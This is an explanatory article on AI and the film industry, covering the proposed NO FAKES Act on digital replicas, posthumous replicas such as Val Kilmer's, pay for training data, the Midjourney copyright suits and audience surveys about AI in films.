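The bill would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice and likeness. It covers only replicas that are newly made by computer, highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. The replica must also show that person in something they didn't perform, or materially change the fundamental character of something they did. Brightening the ferry scene wouldn't create a replica under the bill, but turning Ruth's confession into a boast probably would.

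The bill doesn't cover a synthetic performer who resembles nobody. If an AI-generated character looked like a real nurse in Ohio, the studio wouldn't be liable as long as the resemblance was purely coincidental and either the nurse wasn't publicly known or the nurse's likeness had no commercial value. Under the bill, a disclaimer in the credits isn't evidence of coincidence.

### Limits on licences

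A living person could license the right but couldn't sell it outright, and creditors couldn't take it in bankruptcy. A licence would last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

The rules for children are stricter. A licence could last five years at most, would end when the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. These limits would address much of the worry about child voice actors whose parents sign for them.

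When a licence ran out, the company could keep using the replicas it had already made under its terms. If Ruth's actor licensed her replica in 2028 for a film released in 2030, the studio could still show the film in 2050, but it would need a new licence to put her replica in a new scene after the first licence ran out in 2038.

These limits would not apply to a licence governed by a union agreement that addresses digital replicas, including SAG-AFTRA's film contract. The union's own consent rules would apply instead. This exception also covers children. The ten-year limit would therefore mostly help performers outside the union, who are the least likely to have someone to explain it to them.

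### Platforms and damages

A person or studio would be liable for knowingly publishing an unauthorised replica. A company would also be liable for offering a tool designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, or for advertising a tool for that purpose. The maker of a general-purpose video generator would usually not be liable, even if some customers used it to copy actors.

Once an online platform such as YouTube received a valid complaint, it would have to remove the video as soon as practical, and then remove matching copies that people uploaded later. It would recognise these copies by their digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file. It wouldn't otherwise have to search for replicas.

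A winning plaintiff could claim either the losses suffered plus the violator's profits from the replica, or the amounts below, whichever was greater.

| Who broke the rule | Minimum damages for each work |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't an online platform | $25,000 |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 |
| A platform that didn't | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

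A careless platform would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 transmissions of one video, which could take only seconds for a popular clip. For a studio with a $100 million film, $25,000 is trivial, and the greater threat would be losing some of the profits or having a court block the release. A court could also add punitive damages for wilful violations.

The exceptions cover news, documentaries, biographical drama, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. A film about a real actor's life could therefore portray the actor with a replica, even if some scenes were invented, unless it gave the false impression that the actor had taken part. Fleeting uses are also exempt. None of these exceptions apply to sexually explicit material.

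The bill would override state claims over replicas in films and other expressive works, except those based on laws that existed on 2 January 2025, one day after the California and New York contract laws took effect. It would also preserve Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects voices and which the bill's sponsors drew on. Performers would keep the older state protections, and studios would still face rules that differ by state.

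### Is it censorship?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the Senate's AI deepfakes bill "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Suppose a comedian posts a satirical AI video of a senator, and the senator's office complains. The platform may owe damages if it wrongly keeps the video up, but loses only one video by removing it.

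Supporters reply that the bill already protects speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office points to a counter-notice procedure, which lets people contest a removal, and to an exemption for libraries and archives (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*). The National Association of Broadcasters told Congress in June that the bill preserves First Amendment protections (Patience, 2026, *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act*). Its members broadcast news and satire, so they have some reason to care about those protections. Roll Call reports that TikTok and YouTube also support the bill, and that more than 16,000 people signed SAG-AFTRA's letter in favour.

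The text gives supporters two better arguments. First, anyone who knowingly sends a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who failed to consider the satire exception in good faith would be treated as knowing the complaint was false. Second, if a platform had a registered contact for complaints and reasonably believed a video wasn't an unauthorised replica, it would owe only actual damages if a court disagreed. Those damages might be close to nothing for a joke about a senator.

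The counter-notice procedure is much less convincing. The senator's office could complain with an electronic signature, but the comedian would have to sign on paper in front of a notary, swear to the claim under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform could then choose whether to restore the video, but would have to wait at least 14 days before doing so. By then a joke about Tuesday's debate would have lost most of its relevance, and many people would give up.

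The EFF and NetChoice have the stronger case on this point, at least for topical satire and for people without lawyers. Congress could fix the problem fairly easily by letting both sides sign electronically and requiring platforms to restore a video promptly unless the person who complained goes to court. An actor could still have a clone of her voice removed under these changes.

The EFF also warns that the bill could weaken performers' own rights by letting them license their likeness to a studio or record label (Complete Music Update, 2026). A company with more bargaining power could make that licence a condition of the job. The ten-year limit on licences reduces the harm, but ten years may be most of a performer's career. Companies can already ask for such licences, often for longer periods, and the bill would make them shorter and more specific for people without a union.

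### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). But four senators, Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, raised concerns at the same meeting, mostly about free speech.

The committee formally sent the bill to the full Senate on 24 June (U.S. Senate, *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026*, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as number 446 on the Senate's calendar, so the Senate can take it up but doesn't have to.

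On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee. *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Chapman, 2026) reports that he argued it might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

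The bill can still get an ordinary vote despite the objection. But if it hasn't passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again. If it became law, it would take effect after 180 days and wouldn't apply to contracts that people had already signed.

### Denmark and China

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a right over one's likeness to the country's copyright act. The draft would forbid people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's face, voice or other personal features without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. Protection would last for 50 years after death. Performers would also get a right against imitations of their performances.

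The Danish government's measure would put a personal right in the copyright act. News reports have often described it as giving Danes copyright in their own faces, which is a little misleading because nobody would have to create anything to qualify. The government aimed for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but a target date doesn't show that parliament passed it, so it's safer to treat the measure as a proposal unless an enacted text confirms otherwise.

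China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids using information technology to forge someone's portrait and generally requires the person's consent to make or publish one. It extends the portrait rules to voices. These are personality rights, which everyone has whether or not their name is valuable.

The Beijing Internet Court applied the code to a cloned voice in April 2024, in a case very like Lehrman's. A voice actor named Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company gave the recordings to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech product. Yin discovered the voice in other people's videos. The court held that the media company's rights in the recordings didn't include permission to make an AI version of the voice, and awarded Yin 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000.

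Yin's case depended on whether listeners could recognise the voice, and Yin didn't need to prove that anyone had used it in an advert. This test is simpler than New York's and closer to the one in the NO FAKES Act. The Danish proposal would also apply outside advertising. However, the compensation in Yin's case was modest for a product that could replace a narrator indefinitely.

### Opt-in and opt-out

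An opt-in system bars a company from using a person's likeness until they agree, while an opt-out system allows it until they object. Two disputes over AI video generators show that people's control over their likeness depends greatly on which system a company chooses and whether its filters work.

OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025 with an app for sharing videos, and set different rules for living people, fictional characters and the dead. Living people had to opt in by recording a short video of themselves, and chose who could use their likeness. Studios at first had to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. Users could generate videos of dead public figures without asking anyone's permission.

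Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, despite OpenAI's opt-in rule for living people. He went to SAG-AFTRA, and in an October joint statement with Cranston, the union and talent agencies, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its filters. OpenAI had also said it would give the owners of characters more control, closer to the opt-in rule for people.

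Sora protected dead people less than living ones. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI blocked his likeness only after his estate complained. It then let representatives of other recently deceased public figures request the same block. This opt-out system works only for people whose representatives are paying attention. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

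ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Within days, a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt had spread around the world. The film-maker who posted it said he had used a two-line prompt. Studios and SAG-AFTRA protested, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. It had already suspended a feature that produced a voice from a photograph of someone's face, after a Chinese technology reviewer found that the feature had reproduced his voice.

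Cruise and Pitt had to object after the fact, even though the company's home country has a law that requires consent. Such a law does little to protect people if the software can generate their likeness without a check for consent.

The argument for opt-out is that it's cheaper and lets more people make things, since a company can't easily contact everyone whose face might appear in a prompt. That argument is reasonable for old buildings or styles of lighting, but weak for faces and voices. The company can refuse to generate recognisable people by default, as OpenAI tried to do, and most users don't need Tom Cruise's likeness to tell a story. Opt-out also puts all the work on performers, who would have to find every new service and file a separate request with each.

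The NO FAKES Act combines opt-in and opt-out. It is formally opt-in, because nobody may publish a replica without permission. But a platform that hosts other people's videos has no duty to act until it receives a complaint, and the makers of general tools like Seedance would mostly not be liable for what users create. For the actor playing Ruth, enforcement online would still feel a lot like opting out, except that platforms would also have to keep later copies of the same video down.

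### Val Kilmer in *As Deep as the Grave*

A dead performer can't consent or refuse, so somebody else has to decide whether their face and voice can be used. The most discussed recent example is *As Deep as the Grave*, an independent film by the writer-director Coerte Voorhees about archaeologists in the American Southwest. Val Kilmer agreed to play a priest, Father Fintan, but was too ill to film any scenes before he died in April 2025. The film-makers then used generative AI to create his performance, and made this public in March 2026.

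Kilmer consented to the part, but it is less clear whether he ever consented to a replica in this film. In 2021, after throat cancer had damaged his voice, he worked with a British company, Sonantic, on an AI version of it. His daughter Mercedes has said that he was optimistic about new technology, so it is plausible that he would have approved of the replica. But his support for a tool that restored his voice doesn't establish that he agreed to a whole performance he would never see.

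His estate and children supported the replica, and the filmmakers say they paid the estate and followed SAG-AFTRA's guidelines. They haven't published the fee.

Which law applies depends partly on where Kilmer was legally resident when he died, because some states let heirs inherit publicity rights and others don't. He died in Los Angeles. Under California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, anyone who uses a replica of a dead personality in a film without the rights holder's permission owes at least $10,000. The right lasts for 70 years after death. The law has exceptions for documentary and biographical portrayals, but Kilmer was playing a priest, not himself. If California law applies, the producers needed the estate's consent, and they say they got it.

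California law also lets heirs who own the right consent to an entirely new role, regardless of what the performer would have wanted. The NO FAKES Act would do the same nationally. Heirs could license a replica in a signed document that describes the intended uses, and the ten-year limit would not apply because it protects only the living.

Letting heirs authorise a replica of a dead performer is legally simple, but it isn't informed consent, since the performer was never told about the role. Heirs may know the performer's wishes better than anyone, but they also receive the money. A replica also differs from a sequel authorised by a dead author's family, which people accept. The sequel has another writer's name on the cover, while the replica appears to show the performer making choices they never made.

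Kilmer's case is about as favourable to heirs as a case can be, because he had accepted this role. James Dean's case is much harder. In 2019 producers who had his family's permission announced that a digital Dean would appear in a Vietnam War drama. Dean died in 1955, before American combat troops went to Vietnam. Actors heavily criticised the plan, and the film doesn't seem to have been made.

Performers can leave instructions for how their likeness may be used after they die. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years through a trust. A will or trust could also allow some roles and forbid others, or require the heirs to turn down anything the performer hadn't discussed with them. Few actors are likely to have left such instructions before AI made the question urgent.

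Under the NO FAKES Act, heirs would control a performer's voice and likeness for ten years after the performer's death. They could renew that control in five-year periods, up to a total of 70 years, by showing that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. An old film still on sale would be enough, so renewal would be mostly a formality for a star like Kilmer, and his heirs could keep control until 2095. Dean reached the 70-year limit in September 2025, so under the bill a producer who wanted him for a new role wouldn't need his family's permission.

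## Are writers, artists and actors paid when their work trains AI?

Writers, artists and actors are usually not paid when their work trains AI. The rules on digital replicas protect people the audience can recognise, but a model can learn from thousands of performances without recognisably copying any of them. The 2026 American contracts require studios to tell the unions about some training licences (permission, usually paid for, to train a model on existing work), but don't guarantee writers or actors a share of the money. Illustrators who say AI companies copied their pictures without asking have had to sue, and their best-known case has no trial date.

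### Why training is harder to pay for than a replica

When a studio uses a replica of the actor playing Ruth, everyone knows whose face it is, and the studio can estimate how many days of work the replica replaced. An estimate of four days put the payment at $5,132.

Training has no such unit. A video model learns by reconstructing footage repeatedly while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The ferry film might slightly improve how the model draws rain, wet hair and two people avoiding each other's eyes. But training on thousands of other films changes the same numbers, and nobody can later identify the part of the model that came from Ruth's confession.

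In principle, a developer could measure a film's contribution to a model by training the model again without the film and comparing the results. That would be extremely expensive, and the two models would probably be hard to tell apart. Cheaper methods give only rough estimates. Even an exact figure for the film wouldn't settle how much of it belongs to the actor, the screenwriter or the person who lit the scene.

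It is clear whom to pay when a developer trains a model on one person's work, as in the experiment that fine-tuned GPT-4o on one author's books at a time. People may still disagree about how much to pay.

### Who owns the work

Studios usually own the films and scripts they commission, so payment for a training licence goes to the studio first. Written By, the WGA's magazine, says that because the studios own the copyright, the union has urged their chief executives to "come off the sidelines" and act against AI developers.

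A storyboard that an employee draws for a studio normally belongs to the studio too, but illustrators usually own the pictures in their own portfolios, so they can sue over them. Nora, who wrote the ferry film, generally can't sue over her script, and the actor who played Ruth generally can't sue over her performance.

### Following a $50 million licence

Suppose a studio licenses 1,000 films and their scripts to an outside AI company for $50 million, and the company uses them to train a video generator that it sells to the public. If the fee is divided equally among the films, the ferry film brings in $50,000.

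The studio receives the entire licence fee and must give the WGA and SAG-AFTRA written notice of the licence. Either union can then ask for a meeting to discuss it, "including remuneration, if any". The studio has to attend but doesn't have to offer anything. It can also ask for a confidentiality agreement, so union officials might learn the price but be unable to tell Nora.

Neither Nora nor the actor is guaranteed anything. The WGA clause sets no deadline for the notice and applies when a company "grants" a licence, so the studio could presumably sign first and tell the union afterwards. By then it would be late to add a writers' share to the price.

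The notice is still useful because a union might otherwise hear about a deal only from the press. The notice could also let negotiators go into the 2030 contract talks knowing what the licences are worth. The directors' union gets notice of training licences too.

### What triggers the two clauses

Both clauses apply only when the company receiving the licence is unaffiliated with the studio, the studio gets paid, and the AI system is generative, public-facing and commercially available. The WGA clause covers "literary material", and SAG-AFTRA's covers performances in a production's picture or soundtrack, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

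| What happens | Notice to the WGA | Notice to SAG-AFTRA |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company pays to train a public video generator on finished films | Probably | Yes |
| An outside company pays to train a public chatbot on scripts alone | Yes | No |
| The studio licenses its films to a sister company | No | No |
| An outside company builds a private model for the studio | No | No |
| The studio trains its own model | No | No |
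| An AI company copies the films without a licence | No | No |

The WGA tells members that the contract clause covers scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause itself mentions only literary material. If a studio licensed footage without the scripts, it could argue that it owed the writers no notice. The union would presumably reply that the film contains the script.

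The WGA clause also requires that the training be "for the purpose of creating new outputs", a phrase that doesn't appear in the agents' summary of the actors' clause. This phrase might exempt a licence to train a filter that recognises and blocks a studio's characters. It probably won't matter much otherwise, because generative models are made to produce new material.

The exemption for affiliates could matter much more. Amazon owns a film studio and also develops AI models, so neither clause would cover a licence between the two businesses.

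### The licences so far

Studios have announced few licences for AI training. In September 2024 Lionsgate, which makes the *John Wick* films, gave Runway access to its library to build a custom model for the studio's own use. The companies didn't publish a price. A year later TheWrap reported that the project had run into problems, partly because the library was too small to train the model Lionsgate wanted. A private model like this would not trigger either of the 2026 clauses.

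In December 2025, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters. The deal licensed what users could generate, not the use of films for training, and it excluded actors' faces and voices. OpenAI announced Sora's closure about three months later.

There is little public evidence of what film footage is worth for training. In early 2025, AI companies were reportedly paying YouTubers about $1 to $4 a minute for unused video. At the top rate, a two-hour film would earn $480. A studio would surely charge more for a finished feature, but the $50,000 in our example may be too high.

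### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios allege that Midjourney copied their films and produces pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Midjourney took in about $300 million in 2024, so the maximum damages on 2,000 works would roughly equal that year's revenue.

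Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. It has also asked the studios how they use AI themselves, a request their lawyer, David Singer, called a "fishing expedition". In a July 2026 filing, Midjourney argued that if the studios train internal models for storyboarding or story ideas, this would show that training on unlicensed work is normal in the industry (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*).

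Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* reports that the court had allowed only limited disclosure on this point. But in August the judge questioned those limits and suggested that the studios' own AI work could be relevant to fair use, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

The studios have won access to Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to list the films Midjourney used instead of guessing.

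As of mid-October, the judge had not ruled on Midjourney's attempt to remove one claim, that it is liable for its users' infringement. Midjourney relies on a March Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios say the decision still lets them sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The court has not decided whether Midjourney's training was fair use.

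The same three studios are suing the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator, Hailuo AI. A judge refused to dismiss that case on 22 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

SAG-AFTRA has sometimes sided with the studios against AI companies. In a statement reprinted by Fanboy Factor, it joined Disney in objecting to "mass infringement" by Google. But if Midjourney paid the studios damages for past copying, the training clauses wouldn't require them to notify anyone, because damages aren't a licence. The clauses would cover a settlement that included a paid licence for future training, since Midjourney is an outside company with a public product. The studios might then have to discuss pay with the unions, but they still wouldn't owe them a share of the money.

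### What the fair use rulings imply for films

American courts decide whether copying is fair use by considering its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases, and judges have disagreed about them.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge found that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which LexisNexis calls the largest known copyright payout in American history. The payment, about $3,000 a book, was for the pirated copies, not for the right to train. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month as the *Bartz* ruling. According to the law professor Contreras's (2026) summary, the judge in that case said that training is usually not fair use, but that the authors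 lost because of poor lawyering.

The first appeals court ruling came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the use wasn't fair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose.

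Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) sees the decision as a warning to companies like Midjourney (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*), but Authors Alliance, an authors' group, says it "does a disservice to fair use" (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). The court stressed that Ross's tool wasn't generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling doesn't bind the California courts hearing the Midjourney and MiniMax cases.

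The studios seem better placed than the book authors who lost to Meta. A video generator makes the same kind of product as the studios, so their case is closer to Ross than a case against a general chatbot would be. The studios can also show the judge AI-generated images of their characters, such as Darth Vader. If they can prove that a market for training licences exists, they can claim that unlicensed training deprives them of fees.

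The pictures of Darth Vader are strong evidence of what Midjourney produces, but weaker evidence on whether it is legally allowed to train on films. A court could order Midjourney to block famous characters and still allow the training. That would help Disney much more than the makers of the ferry film, because users are unlikely to ask for Ruth by name. The filmmakers' only real claim would be about training.

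The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus forming in February that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours developers. The next major ruling may come in the authors' and newspapers' cases against OpenAI. Midjourney and Runway filed briefs in those cases in October supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, while some law professors and AI start-ups supported the authors, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). If training is fair use, AI companies will pay studios only for material they can't get otherwise, such as high-quality masters and unreleased footage.

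### The artists' complaint and the developers' reply

Illustrators and other artists filed the first class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway over the use of their work in training sets of billions of images, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide it without a trial.

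Artists object that AI companies copied their pictures without consent or payment and now sell a service that competes with them. The Art Directors Guild made a similar complaint in its dispute with Martin Scorsese. An illustrator who spent ten years developing a style may lose a job to a model trained partly on their paintings.

Developers reply that a model learns from pictures much as an art student does, and that copyright has never let artists charge people for learning. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that restricting training threatens everyone's freedom to learn from existing work. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* emphasises benefits that it attributes to fair use, such as faster scientific discovery. Developers also say they couldn't practically find and pay the owners of billions of images.

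The comparison between training AI and teaching an art student is persuasive about style. If copyright covered a way of painting winter light, human artists would often be suing each other. The comparison is less persuasive about competition, because one art student can't supply millions of customers at once. The argument that licensing training material is impractical has also weakened, since Adobe and the video company Moonvalley have built models they say were trained on licensed or public-domain material.

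The unions sometimes overstate their case too. Written By says AI models get "all of their value" from stolen work, which leaves out the computing and engineering. A fair payment would probably be some fraction of a model's revenue, and the four main proposals differ over who would set that fraction and who would receive the money.

### Four ways to pay

| Proposal | How it works | Who gains most | Who gains least |
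|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | Nobody may train on a person's work until that person agrees | Famous people, and artists who own their work | People whom a studio can easily replace |
| Collective licensing | An organisation licenses many people's work and divides the fee | People with a lot of work in the collection | People who don't belong to the organisation |
| Statutory levy | A law makes AI companies pay into a fund | People whose work is hard to trace or already in a model | People who want to refuse |
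| Share of residuals | Studios pass on part of each licence fee | Credited writers, directors and actors | Storyboard artists, and anyone whose work an AI company took without a licence |

Of these options, only opt-in lets each person refuse. It suits a model built on one person's work, but it suits a general model much less well, because one illustrator's pictures add so little to a collection of billions that a developer can leave them out instead of paying. In film, a studio could also make consent a condition of the job, much as German dubbing actors say Netflix has done.

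Collective licensing gives people more bargaining power because a developer can't do without everyone's work. Adobe offers a rough example of how to divide the money. It has paid bonuses to contributors whose stock pictures helped train its Firefly image generator, based on how many pictures they supplied and how often customers licensed them. This formula doesn't measure how much each picture contributed to the model, but it is simple enough to administer. Adobe set the terms itself, but an independent collective could bargain for better ones. Film unions would need the studios' cooperation, because the studios own most of the work the unions would be licensing.

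A levy on AI companies could pay the people who made a work even if they don't own the copyright, as long as the law reserves part of the money for them. Many European countries already charge a levy on devices that can copy films and music. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a similar system for AI. Developers would owe royalties based on their revenue and could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and rights holders couldn't refuse. The payments might be tiny, though. A 2% levy on Midjourney's 2024 revenue would raise $6 million, which is $6 each if split among a million artists.

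A share of residuals would be the easiest to run in Hollywood, because studios already track who is owed what. The WGA contract has a 1.2% residual on some foreign licence fees. At that rate, Nora would get $600 of the ferry film's $50,000. Actors commonly share 3.6% when a feature is sold to television, which would be $1,800 for the whole cast. The unions could argue for a much larger percentage because a trained model, unlike a foreign broadcast, might replace their members.

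For Nora and the actor, a residual share is the most realistic improvement, since the unions could win it in 2030 without a new law. It wouldn't help an independent illustrator, who needs either a court victory or a levy. All four schemes would work better if developers had to disclose what they trained on, because without that information people often can't tell whether anyone owes them money. The WGA has endorsed a federal bill that would require this disclosure.

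## Do audiences and awards bodies care who made the work?

In surveys, Americans mostly accept AI in visual effects and dubbing, and mostly object to it in scripts and acting. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, now makes much the same distinction in its rules. It's less clear whether viewers act on their objections, partly because they rarely know which productions used AI.

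### What viewers object to

The most detailed survey is YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), which asked 1,106 adult US citizens that October whether it was acceptable for filmmakers to use AI in 15 ways "when making a movie". The respondents came from YouGov's volunteer panel, weighted to match the adult population, and the margin of error was 4 points. The table shows results for 11 of the 15 uses and leaves out people who weren't sure.

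| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% |
| Dialogue in a language the actors don't speak | 45% | 33% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45% | 34% |
| Voiceover narration | 42% | 39% |
| De-ageing an actor | 38% | 40% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
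| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% |
| An AI character in a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all actors with AI characters | 11% | 75% |

By these figures, most people would accept the AI-generated sea behind the ferry but object to a synthetic Joan. Voice work falls in between. People are fairly relaxed about AI dubbing, which German voice actors are fighting, and evenly divided on AI narration.

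The wording of the questions matters a great deal, and a producer and a union could each quote this survey accurately but give opposite impressions. A third of respondents accepted a film in which AI generates all the visuals and sound from a human script, but only 11% accepted replacing all the actors. The first film wouldn't have human actors either. Respondents may not have noticed this, or the word "replacing" may have made them think of people losing their jobs.

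The media data company Luminate found a similar order but less enthusiasm in *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026). The share comfortable with AI effects exceeded the share uncomfortable by 10 points, while in YouGov's survey the acceptable answers led by 40. Luminate let people say they were indifferent, and about a third did, which probably explains some of the difference. Comfort also narrowly exceeded discomfort for sound effects (11 points), animation (7) and dubbing (2). Digital replicas and synthetic performers caused the most discomfort. The article gives no sample size, so small leads like the one for dubbing don't mean much.

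Luminate reports that interest in watching AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025.

British opinion seems similar. In a YouGov poll cited by Duke University, 48% thought it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI and 39% didn't. Majorities accepted it for effects, translation and dubbing.

Young adults are surprisingly hostile to AI in film and television. In YouGov's American survey, 76% of those aged 18 to 29 objected to an AI character in a human role, against 56% of those aged 30 to 44. Only 49% of the youngest group accepted AI effects, compared with 74% of people over 65. Teenagers may be different. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) reports that people aged 13 to 17 were more interested than not in AI-assisted work of every kind. On AI-scripted films and television, they were 58 points more positive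 than people aged 18 to 24. That gap is suspiciously large for neighbouring age groups, and I'd want a second survey to confirm it before a studio planned around it.

Luminate also found that people over 55 were the least interested in AI-assisted work, although YouGov's oldest respondents were the most accepting of AI effects. Both findings can be true, since people can think something is acceptable and still not want to watch it.

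### Changing the label but not the work

Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey that asked people to name a favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it with no humans involved. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

Experiments can measure how much people care who made a work by showing them the same work under different labels. In 2025 Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside GPT-4 versions. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones. A "human" label raised a passage's chance of being preferred by 13.7 percentage points, which is a small effect by the usual convention (a Cohen's h of 0.28, where 0.2 counts as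 small and 0.5 as medium). When thirteen AI models did the same task, the effect was much larger, at 34.3 points.

Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College tested whether people would pay less for a story they believed was by AI. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, then told half of their roughly 650 American readers that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Those told it was by AI judged it more predictable and less authentic. But when the story broke off halfway, both groups gave up about the same amount of time and of their payment for taking part to read the ending. Afterwards, nearly 40% of the participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

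This is the best evidence that people act on their objections less than they say they will. But the readers had already started the short story, and curiosity about an ending is a strong motive. People decide whether to go to the cinema before they have seen any of the film. Neither experiment used film or acting, where YouGov found the strongest objections.

### What people watch

The viewing figures are hard to interpret because audiences often learn about the AI afterwards, if at all. The Argentine series *El Eternauta* had about 10.8 million views on Netflix in its first days in spring 2025. Netflix did not reveal until July that AI had generated a shot of a collapsing building, so the early viewers had no chance to object. The same must be true of many of the roughly 300 titles on which Netflix has used AI.

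A few films kept their audience after their use of AI became public. In 2024 some horror fans called for a boycott of *Late Night with the Devil* over three AI-generated still images, but the film gave its American distributor, IFC Films, a record opening weekend of about $2.8 million. In January 2025, in the middle of awards season, the editor of *The Brutalist* said the film had used AI to adjust its stars' Hungarian pronunciation. The film took about $50 million worldwide, and Adrien Brody won the Oscar for best actor that March. *Emilia Pérez* extended a lead actress's vocal range with software from the company whose software *The Brutalist* used, and won two Oscars, according to Duke.

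All these films used AI in ways that a majority of people accept, though sometimes a narrow one. Even *Young Washington*, which used it for whole settings, had human actors. No film with a synthetic lead has yet had a wide release, so there are no ticket sales to compare with the 65% who object to one.

People also don't have to act on their survey answers, and many respondents would never have bought a ticket anyway. YouGov found that 53% of Americans would be less interested in a live-action film that included an AI-generated character. Suppose 40 out of every 1,000 people would have paid to see the ferry film before the studio announced a synthetic Joan. If those 40 resemble everyone else, about 21 of them lose some interest. If a quarter of the 21 stay at home, the film loses about 13% of its customers rather than 53%.

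Even so, 13% would be a bad bargain. Ten days of an actor's minimum pay for Joan came to $12,830. If the studio keeps about $6 from each ticket, losing around 2,100 customers would cancel the saving.

Many of the objectors might not notice Joan if nobody told them. Only 41% of YouGov's respondents thought they could recognise an AI-generated character, and people tend to overrate their ability to spot AI-generated material.

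A small, angry group can still matter. Complaints were enough to end Amazon's AI anime dubs and the cinema run of *Thanksgiving Day*.

### The rules for the 2027 Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) on 1 May. Under these rules, a role can compete for an acting award only if it appears in the film's legal billing and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays "must be human-authored". The rules cover films released in 2026, for the ceremony on 14 March 2027.

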